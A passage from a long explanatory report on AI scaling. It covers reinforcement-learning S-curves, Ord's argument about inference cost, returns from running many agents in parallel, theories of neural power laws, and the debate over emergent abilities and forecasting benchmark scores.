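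The ceiling depends on the training recipe, however. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches of problems and longer reasoning also raised it, though both slowed early progress. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. These are all refinements of known methods, and developers who keep finding them can keep moving to new S-curves with higher ceilings.

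A developer may be unable to tell from early results whether gains will level off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted two curves to reinforcement-learning runs on a 14-billion-parameter model: the S-curve, and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Both matched the data almost perfectly over the range used for fitting. When the runs were extended to nearly twice the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code flattened as the S-curve predicted. Meta has reported straight-line gains for its 2026 model Muse Spark, according to Cheng and colleagues, but the middle of an S-curve also looks like a straight line. Forecasts were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

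The same experiments provide evidence on whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use its old ones more reliably. Cheng's team counted the problems that each model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. Most commonly, especially in mathematics, training raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, training raised the single-attempt success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

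When the team sorted solutions by strategy, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen is a small sample, so those strategies may have been rare in the base model rather than new. In a simplified mathematical model, Cheng and colleagues prove that shifting weight among existing strategies is enough to raise or lower the share of problems solved. The proof doesn't rule out that training also creates new strategies. If training mostly reweights existing ones, what reinforcement learning can achieve is limited by what the model learned in pretraining.

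### Ord's argument about cost

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that much of the recent progress comes from using more computation per answer. In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* (2025), he compared Anthropic's reasoning model Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its base. He estimated how the reasoning model's accuracy rose with the number of tokens it wrote. He then used this trend to estimate how much it improved on the base model with answers of equal length, and credited the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

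| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens. A company can spread the one-time cost of training over all its customers, but it pays for these tokens at every use.

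The figures come from one pair of models, and the split depends partly on how the gains are counted. Ord notes that Sonnet 3.7 can make good use of 30 times as many tokens because reinforcement learning taught it to. The base model might gain little from using that many. His percentages therefore show how much of the improvement a company has to pay for each time the model answers, but not how much would have happened without the training.

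Ord also argues that reinforcement learning scales badly. According to Epoch AI's summary of his reading of the o1 charts, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from around 20% to around 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times the compute.

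The early increases in reinforcement learning took little compute because they started from a small base. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Ten times as much would have raised total training compute by about a third. A further tenfold increase would have multiplied the total by about 3.5. Compute for reinforcement learning can therefore grow very fast for only a few years before it has to slow to the growth rate of total training compute.

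Epoch AI considers the 10,000-fold figure weakly supported, since Ord read it off a handful of points on charts without numbers. Methods have also improved, and performance rose more than twice as steeply with Khatri's recipe as with GRPO, a widely used older method. In the S-curve formula, Ord's figure corresponds to a B of about 0.3. With a B of 2, moving from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only four times the compute. The comparison is rough, because the fourfold figure describes a small model on a single set of problems and Ord's describes OpenAI's leading models. Still, with estimates as far apart as 4 and 10,000, nobody outside the companies can say how much the next tenfold increase in compute will improve performance.

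### Has the cost per task risen?

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord examined agents, models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. He used a chart from METR, an organisation that measures agents' time horizons. An agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. Dividing an agent's cost by the hours a person would need gave Ord an hourly rate to compare with a human engineer's $120.

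OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its most economical task length but $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, the longest it could complete half the time. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. xAI's Grok 4 ranged from $0.40 to $13 an hour. Ord concluded that part of the growth in time horizons came from an unsustainable rise in spending. He called the evidence moderate and warned that METR's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates that might be several times too high.

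Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises the main objection, that larger tasks cost more whoever does them, so a model's cost should be compared with what a person would charge. Suppose a model does a one-hour task for $10 and a person charges $120. If the next model does a four-hour task for $40, the cost has quadrupled but is still 8% of the human price, and later models can repeat the step. If the four-hour task costs $240, the share rises to 50%, and one more such step would make the model more expensive than the person. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first, sustainable kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its graphs use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't show how common each kind of progress has been.

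Ord had proposed the same test, so the disagreement is about the facts. His figures give his conclusion only limited support, because he compared hourly cost with time horizon across a few models and did not plot it against release date. GPT-5 came out after o3, and its hourly cost on two-hour tasks was about a third of o3's on tasks of an hour and a half. Grok 4's lowest hourly cost equalled that of Sonnet 3.5, from the year before. These pairs favour Redwood's view, but they are too few to establish a trend.

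Costs also fall after a capability first appears. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million tokens to reach that score, at about a third of the cost. Costs fall because developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, models learn to reason more briefly, and chips improve. Epoch AI cautions that the small models are more brittle and may perform worse in use than their benchmark scores suggest.

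At Epoch AI's rate, o3's cost would fall from $350 an hour to below the human cost of $120 in about six to eight months. Ord expects this kind of delay between when an ability is first demonstrated and when it becomes affordable to use. His argument is therefore a good reason to discount headline results reported without their cost, but a much weaker reason to expect progress to stop.

### Many agents in parallel

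Developers can also use inference compute to run many agents at once. In February 2026, sixteen agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. According to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026), this took two weeks and about $20,000. Later that year, OpenAI announced that around 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, after running for 88 hours, or about a hundred years of agent time in total.

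The futurist Ramez Naam, in a 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion, argues that adding agents increases speed far more than the ability to solve harder problems. If output grows as the square root of the number of agents, doubling output takes four times as many agents. With an exponent of 0.1, it takes 1,024 times as many. Logarithmic returns are worse still, because each doubling of the number of agents adds only the same fixed amount of output, and the gains may even stop. Naam interprets the results of the clearest experiments on larger teams as showing logarithmic or flatter returns. By contrast, he notes, a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling the effective research labour makes AI software improve about 2.6 times as fast. He also objects that the size of the Navier–Stokes run doesn't show how much the additional agents contributed.

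In some experiments, teams of AI agents perform worse as they grow. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes a game in which each agent sees one piece of a hidden flag and the group has to name the country. Average accuracy peaked at 16 agents and then declined, because extra agents added support for wrong answers as well as for the right one.

The kind of task matters at least as much as the number of agents. In Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a coordinated team did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents can study revenue, costs and competitors separately. On a planning task where each step depends on the last, teams did up to 70% worse. Anthropic likewise finds simple swarms useful for problems that split into independent parts, but its agents still have trouble when they must treat one another as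 peers.

These results may understate what teams of AI agents could do. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that many multi-agent systems rely on elaborate written instructions, and predicts that this will change. Developers could apply reinforcement learning to a team's joint result, much as they now apply it to a single model's answer. The low returns Naam describes may partly reflect a lack of such training.

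In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell argues that at any given time only so many researchers can usefully work in parallel, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others and copies of one model tend to share the same biases. In his account, better simulators, faster chips and better coordination would raise this limit, but developing them also takes research. Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied how fast the limit rises. He proposes giving ever larger groups of agents the same length of time to work on the same problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and measuring when the extra agents begin to duplicate work.

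Running more agents can be worthwhile even when average returns diminish steeply, if one success is enough. If a single agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof, 10,000 independent agents have a 63% chance that at least one will succeed. They would add very little to an average score on ordinary problems, because one agent either solves most of them quickly or never solves them. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and if all the agents share the same blind spot, 10,000 may do no better than one. Someone must also be able to recognise a correct proof.

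## Theory: why the curves are power laws and when they should end

Training experiments show that loss falls as a power law over the range tested, but not why. Without knowing the cause, forecasters can't tell how far beyond that range the law will hold. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) described the causes as poorly understood and identified at least three rival explanations for the kind of scaling that matters most for language models.

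When a developer keeps a model's size fixed and trains it on more and more data, random quirks of the sample average out, as they do in a larger opinion poll, and the loss approaches the best that this model can reach. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) shows that the remaining gap shrinks as 1/D, where D is the amount of data. This is a power law with an exponent of 1, so ten times the data removes 90% of the gap. Widening a network while its data stay fixed has a similar effect. But when neither data nor model size limits the gains from the other, language models improve much more slowly, with exponents of about 0.35 in the refitted Chinchilla formula. The theories below are meant to explain these smaller exponents.

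### Fitting a smooth surface

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat learning as fitting a smooth function. Suppose the function takes d inputs, so that its domain is a d-dimensional cube. A model cuts the cube into small cubes with side s and uses a flat approximation in each. It needs N = s^(−d) pieces. A flat approximation to a smooth curve is off by an amount proportional to s², and the loss grows with the square of that error, or s⁴. Since s = N^(−1/d),

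L ∝ N^(−4/d)

Halving the side of each piece cuts the loss to a sixteenth but takes 2^d times as many pieces in d dimensions. That is four times as many in two dimensions and about a million times as many in twenty. A high dimension therefore means a small exponent and a power law that lasts over a very wide range of model sizes.

The theory assumes that a network compresses text onto a surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw input, keeping only what helps to predict the next token. Sharma and Kaplan's formula, which sets the exponent at 4/d for a surface with d dimensions, worked well on artificial data generated by random networks with 2 to 19 inputs, but it didn't fit language. The exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan's team had measured implied about 53 dimensions, while the surface inside a GPT-type model seemed to have at least 90, which would give an exponent of no more than 0.044.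 This doesn't refute Sharma and Kaplan, who regard 4/d as a minimum because a function with a simple structure can be easier to learn. But the minimum is little use for forecasting, especially since the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.35 would imply only 11 or 12 dimensions.

Bahri and colleagues found that the relation also became less clear on standard image collections. Their experiments do support the idea that the inputs matter, since using different images or adding noise strongly changed the exponent, while merging the categories into broader ones did not. Barkeshli and colleagues raise a more basic objection for text, which is that tokens are discrete symbols with no obvious smooth surface.

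### Learning skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a model learns many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. A skill might be recalling a fact or adding two numbers. The model first learns the skills that are most often useful.

Suppose the share of predictions that need the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^−(1+a), where a is a positive number. Suppose also that every skill lowers the loss by the same amount whenever a prediction needs it. A model with the first n skills still lacks all the later ones, so the loss it could still remove is proportional to

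Σ k^−(1+a) over all k > n ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ k^−(1+a) dk = n^(−a)/a

The remaining loss therefore falls as n^(−a). The table shows how much of the removable loss is left for two values of a.

| Skills learned | Loss remaining if a = 1 | Loss remaining if a = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 36% |
| 100 | 0.61% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 7.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.006% | 3.3% |

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and the exponent for parameters is also a. The exponent for data is smaller, because a model has to see a skill some minimum number of times to learn it, and rare skills seldom appear in the data. The number of skills learned therefore grows only as D^(1/(1+a)), which makes the exponent for data a/(1+a). With a = 0.35 that is 0.26, well below the 0.37 in the refitted Chinchilla formula. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar shortfall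 for training steps and offers a variant, the Domino model, that makes the two exponents equal. This variant is closer to published results, though the paper doesn't claim that it fully describes scaling.

Michaud's team built a test case from 500 small puzzles. In each, the network had to tell whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4. Networks learned each puzzle rather abruptly, yet the average loss fell smoothly, at roughly the predicted rates. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the team had built the required frequencies into the data.

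To look for the same pattern in real text, the team used Pythia, a family of open language models. It took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those for which training would adjust the parameters in similar ways. In one group, the tokens continued a sequence of numbers. The team had measured an exponent of 0.083 across six Pythia models, leaving out a seventh, the largest, which was off the trend. If the groups are skills, that exponent implies that their sizes should fall with rank along a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Barkeshli and colleagues later refitted the Pythia losses with an irreducible loss included and got nearly twice the exponent, which would move the expected slope to about −1.15. The measurement is too imprecise to favour either predicted slope.

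Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, or skills. Most tokens in their data became easier to predict at several model sizes, so if that is right, predicting each of those tokens would have to depend on several skills. The derivation also ignores the possibility that skills build on one another.

### Packing in more concepts than there are dimensions

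Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, attribute the power laws to how the network stores tokens and concepts. A language model represents each one as a direction in a space with m dimensions, where m is the model's width. The width is at most a few thousand in the models they discuss, while the vocabulary alone has more than 50,000 tokens. Three dimensions have room for only three directions at right angles, so a fourth must overlap with at least one of them. This overlapping storage is called superposition. When one concept is active, it slightly activates those it overlaps with, and this interference adds to the loss.

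If many directions are spread as evenly as possible in m dimensions, the squared overlap between any two is about 1/m. The loss from interference should then fall as 1/m however often each concept appears, unless a few are far more common than the rest. Liu and colleagues confirmed this in small artificial networks. When they made a network store only the most frequent concepts, its loss instead depended on the concepts' frequencies, as in Michaud's theory.

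In four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the overlaps did fall roughly as 1/m, and the loss fell as a power of width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grows as about m^2.52, so a loss proportional to 1/m implies an exponent for parameters of 1/2.52, or 0.40. The refitted value is 0.35, a much closer match than Sharma and Kaplan got for language. The measured overlaps are more specific evidence for the mechanism than the width exponent is, since Bahri's averaging argument also predicts an exponent near 1 when data are fixed. Liu and colleagues did not study how loss depends on data, and they have only a rough argument for why the loss from processing in the layers should shrink at a similar rate.

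### Predicting the exponent from text

None of these theories had predicted a modern language model's exponent from its training text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) did so in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, for the case where data is the only limit. They argue that more data mainly lets a model use words further back in the text.

The statistical relation between two tokens n positions apart weakens as n^(−β). A model can detect this relation only if it exceeds the random noise in the training text, which shrinks as 1/√D, where D is the number of training tokens. The furthest useful distance therefore grows as D^(1/(2β)). Knowing the previous n tokens reduces the uncertainty about the next one, and the further reduction available from a longer context shrinks as n^(−γ). Substituting the furthest useful distance for n gives a data exponent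 of γ/(2β).

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, ten times the data should extend the useful distance by a factor of 3.7 and remove about 35% of the removable loss. Models that the team trained from scratch matched both predictions, with no free constants to adjust. This is the strongest quantitative success of any of the theories, but it covers a narrow range. The useful distance in the experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, while leading models can take in more than 100,000. On WikiText, the relation between tokens weakened at a different rate beyond about 32 positions. The team used only the short-distance rate, but a forecast for much larger datasets would need the long-distance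 rate.

### Power laws from data that contain none

Michaud and Cagnetta each attribute the power law in the loss to a power law in the text. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the text needs to have one. They made a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links and generated sequences by stepping from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour. Neither the frequencies of the points nor those of the steps follow a power law. The losses of small transformers trained to predict the next point still followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Exponential curves fitted these losses worse, with about 7 times the squared error for parameters and 24 times for data.

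This counts against the view that the scaling law merely copies a pattern in the data. The data exponent is less surprising than it looks, because learning a random walk amounts to filling in a table of probabilities, and a program that only counted steps would already improve as 1/D. The power law in model size is harder to explain. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that training finds good solutions more easily in larger models. If so, tuning the training procedure perfectly at every size might in principle remove that power law, since small models often fail to learn solutions they could represent.

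The data still affect the exponent. When the team trained on text generated from the frequencies of token pairs alone, the exponent for parameters was 0.98. It fell to 0.55 for text written by a one-layer transformer and to about 0.50 for real text. So a power law can arise without one in the data, but its steepness depends on what the model has to learn. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, still call the structure of the data a leading explanation, but add that exponents change with how developers prepare the data and train the network.

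### Where the curve should end

All the theories of language models allow for an irreducible loss. When Liu and colleagues extended their curves to infinite width, for example, the loss stayed above zero. But none of the theories gives the size of the irreducible loss without fitting it to trained models.

The power law could also break well above the floor. Sharma and Kaplan expect it to fail when a growing model runs short of data and starts to memorise its training text. They also describe the possibility that the data surface is thick in some directions and very thin in others, like a pancake. A small model cuts the surface only along the thick directions. Once a larger model's pieces are smaller than the pancake's thickness, it has to cut along the thin directions too. The dimension then rises and the exponent drops, which researchers could not predict from small training runs.

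Liu and colleagues think scaling by width is already "reaching its limits" because it is inefficient. Halving the interference requires doubling the width, which takes almost six times the parameters. They observe that models above 70 billion parameters have grown mainly by adding layers, but their theory has no formula for how much extra layers reduce the loss. Cagnetta's team expects the law to fail when the useful distance reaches the longest passage the model can read at once.

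### Changing the exponent

An improvement that lowers the whole curve saves the same factor of compute at every scale, while a larger exponent saves a factor that grows with scale. Sharma and Kaplan interpret the earlier experiments as showing that LSTMs and transformers have similar exponents and differ by a constant factor. On that reading, even the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which Altman measures the next breakthrough against, did not make the curve steeper.

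Choosing training examples carefully might achieve better than power-law scaling. Cagnetta and colleagues credit Sorscher and colleagues (2022) with doing this in theory and in practice. The skill model illustrates why selection helps. Ordinary text contains far more examples of common skills than a model needs. If a developer could pick examples so that each skill appeared just often enough, the number of skills learned would grow in proportion to D, and the exponent for data would rise from a/(1+a) to a. With a = 0.35, ten times the training data would then remove 55% of the remaining loss instead of 45%. In this model, selection saves training compute, but learning ten times as many skills still requires searching 10^1.35, or about 22, times as much raw text, the same increase as without selection.

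A different network might also have a better exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues note that convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, beat transformers on some simple artificial languages, though this may not carry over to real ones. In Barkeshli's small networks, the exponent for parameters was about 0.50 instead of 0.35 with a different rule for setting initial values and learning rates, but those runs also used smaller batches and shorter passages.

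### Why theories of loss don't predict usefulness

All these theories predict the average loss over tokens, which gives a rare skill almost no weight. In the skill model with a = 0.35, only about one prediction in 870,000 needs the ten-thousandth skill. Learning it lowers the loss by about a millionth of the removable total, whether the skill is recalling an obscure football score or finding the key step in a proof. The derivation doesn't relate a skill's frequency in text to its value to a user. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast a particular ability if they could estimate how often it helps to predict the training text, but that requires a list of skills and their frequencies, which nobody has for a large model.

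The derivations also cover only learning from a fixed body of data, not reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues suggest that if two models with the same loss pack their concepts differently, they could differ in how well they reason or how much they gain from reinforcement learning.

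## From loss to abilities: what can and cannot be forecast

Loss is an average over single tokens, but most useful work takes many steps, and one wrong step can spoil the result. Suppose a model gets each step of a 50-step task right with probability p, errors are independent, and the task fails if any step is wrong. The model then completes the task with probability p⁵⁰. The table treats each step as one token, so the loss per step is −ln p.

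| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | Success on a 5-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 33% | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 77% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 95% | 61% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 99.5% | 95% |

When accuracy per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, success on the long task rises from about 0.5% to about 61%, while success on the short one less than doubles. On a test of 100 long tasks, the model with 0.90 accuracy has about a 60% chance of solving none. A researcher who saw only that result could easily conclude that the model lacked the ability.

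### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On short arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOP. In Google's LaMDA models, the jump came at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning, the technique that o1 later built on, helped only from about 10²³ FLOP. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower these thresholds.

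In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. They explained the jumps with the calculation in the table. If the loss per token falls smoothly, so does the error rate per token, but the score rises suddenly on a test that requires a whole string of tokens to be correct.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped as models got larger when only fully correct answers counted, but performance improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by how many digits were wrong. With many more test questions, even the smallest models got more answers fully right than expected by chance.

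In BIG-bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One gives a point only if the output matches the target exactly, and the other, used for multiple-choice questions, only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. The jumps in LaMDA's scores disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice rule with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

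Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought the scoring rule was at best a partial explanation. A lack of partial credit can't explain jumps on tasks where the model only picks one option, and knowing that the loss improves isn't enough to predict the scale at which the score will rise sharply.

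### What later experiments added

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plotted test scores against loss instead of model size. The team trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they reached it through size or longer training. On eight datasets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb.

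The threshold remained on the two exam datasets when the team measured the probability of the correct option, which is a continuous score. The Brier score did improve earlier, but Du and colleagues warn that this need not mean the model is getting better at the task. With four options, a model that puts 100% on a random one has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75 (lower is better), although both are guessing. This weakens the LaMDA result, which relied on the Brier score, but not the arithmetic experiments. Du's evidence is also limited, because two of the four datasets contain the same word problems in different languages and the value of 2.2 applies only to that team's text and tokenizer.

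Other jumps do come from errors that add up. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports a test on which the scores of 19 models stayed near zero until about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training and then rose abruptly. A straight-line fit to the weaker models correctly predicted the five best models' performance on every step except the last, which in one part of the test was a simple division. Since division is hardly a new ability at that scale, the paper suggests that the models had been carrying earlier mistakes into the final answer.

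The dispute is therefore partly about what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps under one score and grows smoothly under a finer one. The jump is real for the person using the model, because a program with one fatal error doesn't run. A smooth score helps a forecaster if small models already show measurable progress on it and its relation to success on the whole task is known. Schaeffer's arithmetic problems met both conditions, but Du's exam questions did not meet the first.

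### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Multiple-choice tests have no long chain of steps, yet their scores are also hard to forecast. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 3% and the most likely wrong answer 2%, with the rest spread over everything else it might write. A larger model gives these two answers 6% and 8%. The loss on the right answer falls from 3.5 to 2.8, but the larger model chooses the wrong one.

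Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely models' results tracked their training compute. On the science test ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When they compared the right answer only with the other listed options, the share fell to about 40%, and it fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong.

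The Brier score did not restore the lost predictability, so the smoother score proposed in the 2023 paper is not enough for this kind of test. A forecaster would also need to know how the probabilities of particular wrong answers change with scale. Schaeffer and colleagues think it may be possible to find scaling laws for those probabilities too.

### Forecasts of test scores

OpenAI had published a successful forecast in 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The formula was

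−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, and α and k are fitted constants. The logarithm turns the pass rate into something like a loss, which is why a power law could fit it.

OpenAI registered the predictions before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems, because a pass rate near zero is almost impossible to measure in a small model, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The forecasts therefore covered only problems that small models could sometimes solve. OpenAI gave another task, Hindsight Neglect, as an example of what remained hard to predict. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

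Researchers who can't afford to train a series of models can study other people's. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the benchmark scores of 77 base models from 21 families. A single combined score, roughly a measure of general ability, explained nearly 80% of the differences between the models, and three such scores explained about 97%. Within each family, general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute.

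Ruan and colleagues then used these few scores to predict results on harder tests. Using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they predicted some abilities that others had called emergent. These abilities followed a smooth S-curve once enough models filled in the gaps. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from a fit to models weaker than GPT-3.5, but because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, they had to put GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests into the formula. A developer can use this method to predict what a finished model can probably do, but for a planned model, the developer must first forecast the scores on simpler tests from compute.

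*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a more direct, two-step forecast, in which one curve predicts loss from compute and another predicts the test score from loss. Small errors in the predicted loss can become large errors in the predicted score. The floor in the refitted Chinchilla formula has a standard error of 0.03. If an error of that size carried over to the loss per step in the 50-step example, the predicted success rate would be off by a factor of e^(50 × 0.03), or about 4.5.

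The second curve often fails too. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined another team's results on 46 tasks to see how each score changed as the loss fell. Scores improved smoothly enough to fit a simple formula on only 18 tasks (39%). On the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much, or showed no trend.

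Details of the set-up could change the result. On a test of questions about a conversation, which of two training collections looked better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or on computer code. A test of common-sense questions gave an irregular curve in one team's experiments and a clean one in another's, which used a different number of answer options. The 39% figure is low enough that a developer should check each task before trusting a curve, though it is not a general success rate for such forecasts, since all the data came from two earlier projects.

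Better methods may fix some of these failures. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fitted formula with a small neural network that also uses the losses on individual tokens, which the usual average hides. It predicted accuracy on 66 tasks 44% better than the standard curves. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) blame poor tuning for much of the trouble with small models. When they tried 4 or 16 training settings at each model size, they could not find even the scaling law for loss, but with 256 they could fit it accurately to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They expect forecasts of abilities to have the same problem because they build on forecasts of loss.

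Loss predicts ability much more reliably when the training data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which models with equal loss had equal abilities even when they differed in size, architecture or tokenizer. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports the same result for models of 14 to 600 million parameters, some trained repeatedly on the same text and others on paraphrases of it. On each task, all the runs fell on a single curve of score against loss. But no one can know how the curve continues below the lowest loss yet reached until someone trains a better model.

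### What a training budget can achieve

These experiments mostly concern base models, but people use models that have also been through post-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score a developer can hope for after post-training, given the compute spent on pretraining. They combined about 5,000 existing results, mainly from a public ranking of open models, with their own tests of 2,400 more models. The models date from 2022 to early 2026.

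For each of six benchmarks, the researchers fitted an S-curve to the 98th-percentile score of models at each level of compute. This boundary describes what good practice achieves, leaving out the many models whose developers handled post-training badly. To test whether the boundary held over time, the researchers sorted the ranked models into four periods, fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next.

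| Benchmark | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Did the boundary hold for newer models? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | Mostly, after an early rise |
| BBH (hard tasks from BIG-bench) | 70.0% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 56.3% | Yes |
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 53.9% | No, it kept rising |
| MUSR (reasoning about long stories) | 53.5% | Yes |
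| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Yes |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This test is lenient, since even a flat line that ignored compute missed the target by only 3.6 points on average across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. On a stricter measure, which counts how far scores lie from the boundary, the S-curve's error was about a fifth lower than the flat line's. The team compared periods only where their ranges of compute overlapped, so the results support predictions for new models of familiar size but provide little evidence about much larger ones.

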